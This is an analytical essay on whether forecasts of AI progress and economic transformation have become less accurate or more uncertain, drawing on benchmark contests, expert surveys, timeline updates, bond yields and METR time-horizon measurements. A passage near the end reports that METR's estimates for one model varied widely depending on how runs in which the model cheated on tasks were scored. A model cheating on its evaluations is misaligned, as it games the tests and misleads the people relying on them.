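Roodman tested his model of world output, in which growth speeds up as output rises, by fitting it only to data up to 1700 and simulating many possible histories from there. Actual output in 1820, $741 billion in 1990 dollars, was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. He repeated this for fourteen dates between 1600 and 2019, each time using only the earlier data.

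If the model were right, the fourteen results would be spread evenly from 0 to 100. One result at the 95th percentile would mean little, because there is a 51% chance that at least one of the fourteen would be that high. But the results for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the model's data by then included the earlier boom. Among fourteen independent results, the chance of three in a row above the 90th percentile is about 1%. Four results since 1990 have instead been low, as growth has been slower and steadier than the earlier record implied.

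These percentiles already account for how far ahead each forecast looks, since the simulated histories spread out over time. So this is evidence that a transition can make forecasts less accurate than distance alone would, even for a model that predicts accelerating growth.

We can't tell from a single episode how much worse forecasts get, or how often. Roodman's series has only two figures for the five thousand years after 10,000 BCE, so we can't run the same test on the start of farming. It also isn't clear why the equation's forecast failed. Perhaps the world of 1820 was harder to foresee from 1700, or perhaps the equation left out whatever drove the industrial revolution, and someone who knew about coal and steam pumps would have done better. Nobody in 1700 was making forecasts of world output that we could check.

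The most useful part of the forecasting record is probably the run of errors in one direction. A forecaster who extrapolates from the past will tend to guess too low while growth is speeding up and too high after it slows. If AI is now approaching a transition, results might repeatedly exceed forecasts. But the same would happen in an ordinary boom, so we can't tell from a string of low forecasts which of the two we're in.

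### One-year forecasts of AI

In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt and his research group started a contest to forecast AI's scores on four benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. MATH contains competition math problems, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level. The other two tested video recognition and the ability to classify images altered to fool the system. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for $5,000 in prizes on each benchmark. They gave full probability distributions for the scores in June of 2022, 2023, 2024, and 2025.

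The table lists the first results, from Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), alongside later ones. The 2023 row is Steinhardt's own forecast, which he reported in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The 2025 figures are from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, which compares forecasters' survey answers with the actual results. Cybench measures skill at hacking, OSWorld at simple computer tasks, and FrontierMath at extremely hard mathematics.

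| Benchmark | Forecast for | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% (far upper tail) |
| MMLU | June 2022 | 57.1% | About 68% (far upper tail) |
| Video recognition | June 2022 | 73.0% | Somewhat higher (upper tail) |
| Altered images | June 2022 | 70.4% | Somewhat lower (lower tail) |
| MATH | June 2023 | Slightly above the result | 69.6% (41st percentile) |
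| Cybench | 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |

The MATH forecast for 2022 was the least accurate by far. The best score was 6.9% when the contest opened, and forecasters expected it to rise by about six points in less than a year, but it rose by 43. They had not expected a score just over 50% until 2025. Steinhardt had thought even that forecast too optimistic, and someone had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do.

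The forecasts missed partly because the platform limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter. Eli Lifland, a participant who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, thought that without the limit there was a 40% chance that his 90% range for MMLU would have included the result, and a 90% chance that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had commissioned a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record, on a website without such a limit. The score AI reached in June 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

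In mid-July 2022, about two weeks after the first forecasts came due, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. The results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, which is about as well as a forecaster could expect to do on two questions. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about equally well. Hypermind's forecasters got MATH within their range but missed on MMLU again, by a wide margin.

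The largest set of results is from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held between June and October 2022. The 169 participants included specialists and superforecasters, who are people with strong records on general forecasting questions. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-range questions had answers. According to the institute's report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the two groups were equally accurate overall. But according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. AI systems scored much higher than participants had expected on the MATH, MMLU and QuALITY benchmarks.

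Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the groups disagreed about the long run. The specialists were more worried, especially about AI, and four months of argument hardly changed either group's views. Because the groups tied on short-range questions, their overall scores don't show which group to believe about the distant future.

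There are signs that forecasts for 2026 also underestimated AI progress. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster checked predictions she had made in mid-January. She had estimated the length of software tasks, measured by how long they take people, that AI could complete with a 50% success rate. By early March, her estimate already looked clearly too low. She had also predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By mid-year she thought she had been wrong about that too, but then decided the case was less clear than she had assumed.

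### Have the errors grown?

Scores can't pass 100%, so a miss of twenty points means more near the top of the scale than in the middle. Comparing odds instead of percentage points accounts for this. For MATH in 2022, the median forecast gave AI odds of about 1 to 7 of solving a given problem. The actual odds were about even, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 7. The factor for MMLU was 1.6. For 2025, the factors were 2.8 on Cybench, 1.8 on OSWorld and 1.03 on FrontierMath. Epoch AI judged the forecasts for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified to be right or fairly close.

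In these figures, forecast errors haven't grown. If anything, they have shrunk, but one very inaccurate forecast accounts for most of the decrease, so it deserves little weight. The record is also far too short to rule out growth. If errors follow a bell curve, an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in their variance requires about fifty independent forecasts from each period. The table has eight, and they aren't independent, because a single new language model can raise scores on several benchmarks at once.

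The benchmarks that forecasters were predicting had also changed by 2025, and nobody knows whether FrontierMath scores in 2025 were harder to forecast than MATH scores in 2022. Bernard could hold the question constant because his trials had several rounds of results. This is harder to do with AI over many years, because a benchmark stops being useful once systems get nearly everything right.

Release dates also add noise to measures of forecast accuracy. Minerva, the system that scored 50.3% on MATH, came out on the day the forecasts fell due. If it had come out a day later, the forecasts would have looked much more accurate, even though the forecasters would have known no more about AI. When progress comes in jumps, a small error in timing can cause a large error in the predicted score for a given day.

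Some of the errors were about what AI could already do. In the first stage of the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for accuracy on the MATH benchmark in 2024 was 55%. They made these forecasts around the time Minerva reached 50.3%, and Steinhardt thinks they didn't take that result into account. A forecaster who starts from an outdated figure will do badly however predictable the next two years are, and figures go out of date sooner when AI is moving fast. This could make forecasts worse as the transition approaches, but forecasters can correct the problem by following the news.

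Two of the four results for June 2022 fell outside forecasters' 90% ranges. If the ranges had been well calibrated and the questions independent, the chance of two or more such misses would have been only about 5%. The real chance was higher because MATH and MMLU both depend on language models and so were not independent, but the ranges were probably still too narrow. Steinhardt thinks that most new forecasters underestimate how wide a 95% range has to be. Such overconfidence can occur even if the future is no less predictable than it used to be.

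### Too low, or too uncertain?

Most of the misses on AI's abilities are on the same side. Forecasters who are always too low have a different problem from forecasters whose errors are becoming more scattered, and a standard identity, which Bernard also uses, separates the two:

average squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

Suppose one forecaster misses four times by 12 points, always too low. Another also misses four times by 12 points, twice too low and twice too high. Both have an average squared error of 144. Adding 12 points to every forecast would remove the first forecaster's error, but no fixed adjustment would remove the second's, so only the second's errors suggest that the future was hard to predict.

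Excluding Steinhardt's, the table has five forecasts with figures for both the median and the result. All five were too low, by 37.6, 10.9, 20, 12.6 and 0.7 points. The average miss of 16.4 points accounts for 64% of the average squared error, or 72% without MATH, which had the largest miss. So in this small sample, most of the squared error comes from expecting too little progress. Adding 16.4 points to every forecast would have cut the typical miss from about 20 points to 12, though nobody knew the right number beforehand.

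Forecasters can learn from a consistent bias. One participant in the 2022 tournament cited the first results of Steinhardt's contest as "a warning to not underestimate future progress", and Steinhardt did well on his next attempt. But forecasters can easily overcorrect. People don't always underestimate change, and someone who adds twenty points to every AI forecast will be badly wrong if progress slows. AI improved more slowly than forecasters expected at classifying altered images. In Farmer and Lafond's tests, technologies improved slightly more slowly than predicted over the longest forecast horizons. Tetlock's forecasters underestimated changes to borders but overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons.

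The tendency of forecasts to be too low might also partly reflect how people choose what to forecast. Benchmarks attract attention when scores on them are rising quickly, and a survey of such benchmarks would find more scores above the forecasts than one that also covered tasks on which AI was making little progress.

If the future were becoming harder to predict, the errors in forecasts made equally far ahead would grow from year to year, even after forecasters corrected for bias. Results would start to fall below the forecast ranges as well as above them. So far, in nearly all the large misses on AI's abilities, results have been above the forecast range, which looks more like forecasters being slow to believe in fast progress than like growing unpredictability.

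A panel that answers similar questions every year would be a much better test than comparing the 2021 contest with the survey for 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute introduced one, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in November 2025, but its record is still short. If its one-year errors grow, researchers will still have to compare them with the amount of progress in each year. Under the relationship Farmer and Lafond found, a technology that improves twice as fast has forecast errors nearly twice as large, so growing errors might mean only that AI was improving faster.

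## Have forecasts about AI spread out or narrowed?

If the future is getting harder to foresee, forecasters' probability distributions should be getting wider. We could see that today, even in forecasts for 2040 or 2100, because forecasters can report their uncertainty long before anyone can score their forecasts.

A published range can widen because individual forecasts become more spread out or because forecasters disagree more. Whether a range counts as wide also depends on whether it is measured in years or relative to the time remaining. A ten-year range is narrow for an event fifty years away but very wide for one that might come in five.

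### What researchers told AI Impacts

The research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers in four surveys when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming science continues undisrupted. The researchers gave this an even chance of happening by 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest one, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts published the latest results in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024.

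In 2016 the combined forecast gave a 10% chance within nine years and a 50% chance within 45. In 2023 it gave a 10% chance within four years (by 2027) and a 50% chance within 24 (by 2047). The gap between the two dates shrank from 36 years to 20, but the forecast did not narrow relative to the time left. The 50% date was five times as far away as the 10% date in 2016, and six times as far in 2023. In Roodman's model of world output, the range for the explosion date similarly shrinks in years but stays a constant share of the time left.

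The combined forecast averages many researchers' probability distributions, so it can't show whether individual researchers have become more certain or have come to agree with one another. In the 2023 survey, individual forecasts differed greatly, and the middle 80% of the averaged distribution ran from a few years to centuries.

An older survey shows less of the disagreement because it reports the median answer for each level of probability. Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, asked experts in 2012 and 2013 when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median expert gave this an even chance by some date between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075, which was about twice as far from 2013. The latest AI Impacts survey gives a date in the same decade, 2042, but for a much harder feat. In 2016, AI Impacts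 respondents had put that feat almost twenty years later than 2042, so the overlap between the two surveys doesn't mean that forecasts stayed the same for twelve years.

AI Impacts also asked when all occupations would be fully automatable. In the table, this date is decades later than the first one. On a plain reading, it shouldn't be later, because machines that do every task better than people can also do every job.

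| Survey | Even chance that machines do every task better | Years away | Even chance that all occupations are automatable | Years away | Second wait ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | about 2136 | about 120 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 | 142 | 3.8 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 74 | 4.1 |

The gap between the two dates fell from 105 years in 2022 to 56 in 2024, but the wait until the second date remained about four times the wait until the first. The gap comes from asking the same population nearly the same question in different words, so it isn't dispersion or disagreement in the ordinary sense. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why it is so large. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among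 the well-known weaknesses of expert surveys. If a change of wording can quadruple the forecast wait, a small change in the ratio from one survey to the next is weak evidence about what researchers believe.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes almost all its questions as identical to those of 2016 and 2022, which makes the three surveys easier to compare with one another than with other forecasts, but the respondents have changed. For the latest survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and AI Impacts counted 1,580 of the replies. It thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues. If those researchers expect transformative AI sooner than academics do, the field as a whole disagrees more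 than the sample does.

### Forecasters who revise every few months

Metaculus has long asked forecasters when the first general AI system will be publicly announced. To count, the system must pass tests that include a long, adversarial conversation with a judge and the assembly of a model car. Over about five years, the forecasters' central estimate fell from around fifty years away to around five. At the end of 2024, they gave a 25% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2031. By July 2026 their median was October 2032, so the median wait had hardly changed in a year and a half. On an easier Metaculus question about "weakly general" AI, which doesn't require a robot, the median was August 2028.

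The best-documented changes of mind are at the AI Futures Project. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), published in December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier models for *AI 2027* had. Three months later, in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his forecast earlier by a similar amount. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

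In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported slightly shorter timelines in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They wrote that they felt "somewhat more confident" because their models and evidence had improved. Less than three months later, they changed their forecasts drastically.

The main reason was a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, on research at the AI company Anthropic. METR spent eleven weeks on the investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* It estimated that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range from 1.5 to 2.8. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's model-based forecast from August, the most aggressive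 in the group, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4%.

All the authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as roughly the point where a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human team without AI. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi quotes Lifland as saying his median had been around 2030.

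A forecaster's median can rationally move by years within a few months if the possible dates are far enough apart, as they were for the AI Futures forecasters. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030. He also gave it a 10% chance of arriving within about a year and a 10% chance of taking more than about 25 years. His 90th-percentile wait was therefore more than six times his median wait. In Roodman's model, the 90th percentile is only 1.32 times the median.

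Kokotajlo's forecasts also include a fixed-date question on which uncertainty rose as the date approached. Early in 2026 he gave such an AI between a 10% and a 27% chance of arriving before 2028, which is between 0.47 and 0.84 bits of entropy. In November he and his co-authors put the chance between 35% and 65%, which is at least 0.93 bits. As he became more certain that the transition was close, his uncertainty about whether it would happen before 2028 increased.

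The same thing happened to the forecaster in the earlier example whose probability rose from 10% to 50%. If METR had found no speedup, Kokotajlo's probability for 2028 would presumably have fallen, and so would his uncertainty.

The different methods in the November update also show how much the choice of unit matters. Their central dates for a superhuman AI researcher run from February 2027 to mid-2028:

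- The February date comes from the group's full model, after the authors discarded every simulated history that didn't match METR's estimate of the speedup. This model lets automation speed up further automation.
- A straight-line extension of AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try, gives July or September 2027.
- Extending the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated gives late 2027.
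- The mid-2028 date comes from an exponential fitted to employees' own reports of how much AI helps them. It leaves out any further acceleration from automation.

The methods give similar dates, all within about sixteen months of each other. But from November 2026, the earliest date is three months away and the latest about nineteen, so the longest wait is about six times the shortest. A government deciding whether it has time to pass a law this winter needs to distinguish between these dates, though someone deciding whether to start a two-year safety project can treat them as the same.

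### Do the forecasters agree more than they did?

The forecasts of some well-known opponents moved closer together for a while. In 2023, Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace 99% of fully remote jobs was 2027, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research organisation Epoch AI, gave a much later date. Over the next two years, Kokotajlo's forecast moved later and Erdil's moved earlier, to a median of 2045 for automating all remote work. In November 2026, Kokotajlo's forecast moved sharply back toward an earlier date.

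People still disagreed after METR's report. The blogger Zvi thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is less than 50% likely, though "not so far under". He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, even without a slowdown. His disagreement is mild. The forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel differed much more, but the panel answered in April and May 2026, before METR's investigation.

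| Forecasters | Event | Condition | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures authors, November 2026 | AI researchers alone are better than the best human team without AI | No deliberate slowdown | 2027 |
| Metaculus crowd, July 2026 | AI passes a set of tests, including assembling a model car | None | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts respondents, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | Science continues undisrupted | 2042 |
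| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | It happens before 2100 | 2050 |

The dates span 23 years, partly because the forecasts are for different events. The date in the last row is also conditional on most panellists agreeing before 2100 that such AI exists, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. If half of that 80% falls before 2050, the chance by 2050 is about 40%, and the unconditional median is later than 2050. The institute's superforecasters gave a conditional median of 2047, only three years earlier than the experts' median.

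Differences in definition matter more as the transition gets closer. Suppose two people both forecast "general AI", but AI will reach one person's threshold for it three years before the other's. When both thresholds are about thirty years away, the difference is a tenth of the wait and hardly anyone notices. Once AI has passed one threshold but not the other, the two people disagree about whether general AI already exists.

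Forecasts about AI seem to have started spreading out. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. The poll defined general AI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for. About 22% said that it already existed, 24% expected it within two years, 19% expected it in three to five years, and 4% said it was impossible. The sample is small, but the answers vary strikingly for a group that shared one definition. Those who think general AI already exists are no longer uncertain about when it will arrive, so a poll like this can show great disagreement among people who each feel fairly sure.

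### What the world will be like in a few years

Fixed-distance questions about what the world will be like are a better test than timing questions of whether the future itself has become foggier.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which an international group of experts wrote for governments, treats a wide range of progress by 2030 as plausible. AI's abilities might level off, keep improving at the current rate, or improve dramatically faster if AI speeds up AI research. The report doesn't assign probabilities to these outcomes, so we can't calculate how spread out its forecast is. The next edition could list the same three outcomes even if its writers had become nearly certain of one.

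IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes an MIT study in which 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025, seeing one another's reasoning between rounds. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. They were uncertain how severe the harm would be, spreading their probabilities across the middle of the severity scale as well as the top. They also disagreed about which risks were most concerning. When they each chose their three greatest concerns, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was on only 27% of the lists.

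Experts can disagree widely even on a narrow question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a handful of famous mathematical problems, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at around 81% or more, and another quarter at around 30% or less. The experts were also individually unsure, since a forecast of 81% or 30% on a yes-or-no question has an entropy of about 0.7 or 0.9 bits, respectively, out of a maximum of 1.

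Economists' growth forecasts look much less dramatic. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* summarises a 2026 study by Ezra Karger and others, who asked 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public to forecast growth under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress to 2030. In the slow case, none of the groups expected growth to accelerate. In the moderate case, they expected an extra 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points of growth a year. In the rapid case, everyone except AI industry insiders expected growth of at most 4% a year.

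Some arithmetic shows why such forecasts stay narrow. Suppose an economist expects growth of 2% a year without rapid AI progress and 4% with it, and is sure of both figures. If she gives rapid progress a 20% chance, the standard deviation of her growth forecast is 0.8 percentage points. If she raises that chance to 50%, the standard deviation rises to 1 point. But if she also expects growth of 20% a year with rapid progress, instead of 4%, it rises to 9 points. So the width of her forecast depends much less on how likely she thinks rapid progress is than on how much she thinks it would raise growth.

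Growth of 4% a year is fast for a rich country, but after a decade it would leave the world economy only about a fifth larger than 2% growth would, which hardly resembles the industrial revolution. Most of these respondents were in effect forecasting rapid AI progress without transformative AI, or at least without its economic effects by 2030. Klement takes their answers as broad agreement that the effect will be moderate. He also notes enormous disagreement among people who expect rapid progress, some of whom think AI will dominate the whole economy. Both can be true if only a small minority holds the extreme forecasts and the study reports medians.

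METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace suggests one way that forecasts a fixed number of years ahead may have widened. If the pace is between 1.5 and 2.8 times the old rate and stays constant, the next five years will bring as much progress as 7.5 to 14 years at the old rate, a 6.5-year range that comes only from uncertainty about the current pace. A forecaster a few years ago who was sure the old rate would continue would have expected exactly five years' worth. She should have been less sure, though, and we don't know how wide a good forecast would have been then.

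### What interest rates can reveal

Financial markets combine the views of people who lose money when they are wrong, and their prices update daily. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that long-term interest rates should rise if investors expect transformative AI, whether they expect it to go well or badly. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer later or expect AI to kill them, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract savings.

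A standard formula for the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) makes this precise:

r = δ + γg + x

Here δ measures people's impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption, γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer, and x is the yearly chance of extinction. With δ at 1%, γ at 1, growth at 2% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. It would be 11% if everyone expected growth of 10%, and 8% if they expected growth of 2% and a 5% chance of extinction each year.

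Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found that across countries, higher expected growth tends to go with higher real interest rates. Since long-term real rates were low by these standards, they concluded that markets weren't expecting transformative AI within the next few decades.

That conclusion concerns what investors think most likely, and it is much weaker evidence about dispersion. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that growth will be 10% a year for thirty years and a 90% chance that it will be 2%. A thirty-year bond pays the same amount in both cases, but with 10% growth everyone would be so rich that the money would be worth very little to them. The bond's price therefore depends almost entirely on the 2% case. The formula's logic implies a thirty-year rate of 3.3%, compared with 3% if investors were certain of 2% growth. Even a 50% chance of 10% growth would raise the rate to only about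 5%. Investors could therefore give transformative AI a 10% chance, and be more uncertain about the future as a result, yet the rate would rise by less than it often moves for unrelated reasons.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, examined how US bond yields changed around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. In their economic model, this means investors either lowered their forecasts of growth or thought extreme outcomes, such as extinction or an economy of great abundance, had become less likely. Greater uncertainty about growth can also lower yields, because people save more when they are nervous, but Andrews and Farboodi found that it didn't appear to explain the fall. If they are right, the AI releases slightly narrowed the range of futures that investors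 took seriously.

This evidence deserves only limited weight. Prices react to the difference between the news and what traders expected, so yields could fall after the release of an impressive model if traders had expected a better one, even if they had grown more confident in transformative AI over the preceding months. There were also few major releases in the period, and other news affects bonds in the same weeks.

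The level of interest rates is also hard to interpret. An investor who is sure the market is wrong about the 2040s may have to wait many years to profit, and few funds can hold a losing position that long. Someone who correctly bets on extinction can't collect, though she can spend more beforehand. And AI companies that borrow heavily to build data centres can push rates up even if lenders expect AI to bring only an ordinary industrial boom.

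Option prices would be a more direct guide to dispersion, because they depend on how far investors think a share or an index might move in either direction. But most traded options expire within a few years, so their prices contain little information about the decades in which many forecasters expect the transition.

### METR's widening intervals

Uncertainty has grown most clearly in measurements of what AI can already do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert takes to complete tasks that the model is predicted to complete half the time. METR publishes an interval around each estimate. The upper bound was about 4.3 times the lower bound for GPT-4, released in 2023, and also for Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. It was about 6.5 times the lower bound for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

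The widening wasn't steady. Claude Opus 4.6 came in between, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for its horizon, so the upper bound was 13 times the lower. Lee explains that to find a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little evidence about where its abilities ended.

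A small calculation shows how loose the upper bound can become. Suppose that a model's chance of completing a task of t hours is

1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

where h is its 50% horizon and k measures how sharply its success falls as tasks get longer. The longest tasks in the test take 16 hours, and the model completes 80% of them. Solving for h gives 16 × 4^(1/k). If k is 2, the horizon is 32 hours. If k is 1, it is 64 hours, and if k is 0.5, it is 256. The results on shorter tasks help to pin down k, but only if the model fails often enough for a pattern to appear. With some 64-hour tasks the three cases would be easy to tell apart, because the model would complete 20% of them in the first case, 50% in the second and 67% in the third.

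Estimates of an AI model's abilities can narrow because the test improves, even if the model is no more predictable. This happened with Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that METR first estimated the model's time horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes. The upper bound was over 20 hours, more than four times the estimate, which METR thought was probably noise from limited data. In January 2026, METR released a new version of the test with more long tasks, and the whole interval for the same model, from lower bound to upper, then spanned a factor of only 4.3.

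Testing models on longer tasks can't remove all the uncertainty. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, its time-horizon estimates ran from 11.3 hours to over 270, a factor of 24, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. More runs would not narrow that gap, because METR would still have to decide whether a model that cheats on a task has shown the ability to do it.

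In November METR extended its measurements again, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In one open-ended task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the time horizon of the best recent models at about a working week, doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, a 40-hour horizon would grow to about 400 hours in a year, and METR would again need longer tasks.

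In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that figures from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on messy real work than METR's chart suggests, and that the gap is growing. If he is right, a narrow interval for the horizon on benchmark tasks would still leave people very unsure what AI can do in an office. METR's update partly supports him, since models did worse on its open-ended tasks than on coding. But a growing gap between two measures isn't evidence that either has become harder to forecast.

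Poor measurement makes timing harder to forecast. In August, Lifland and colleagues explained why they wanted an alternative to METR's time horizons in their model. They said that nobody knows what task length would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite length would. They also said that people disagree strongly about how fast the trend should accelerate, which leads to vastly different dates. So they turned to AI companies' revenue and to estimates of how much AI speeds up those companies' programmers.

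Of the three kinds of question, only measurement has clearly become more uncertain, mostly because there are too few hard tasks and agreed ways to score them. Since 2016, forecasts of when the transition will come have narrowed when measured in years, but not relative to the time left. Whether it will come by a particular date, such as 2028, can still become more uncertain as that date approaches. Forecasts of the world a few years ahead range from stagnation to upheaval. They may well have widened, but no one has asked the same question about the same number of years ahead for long enough to find out.
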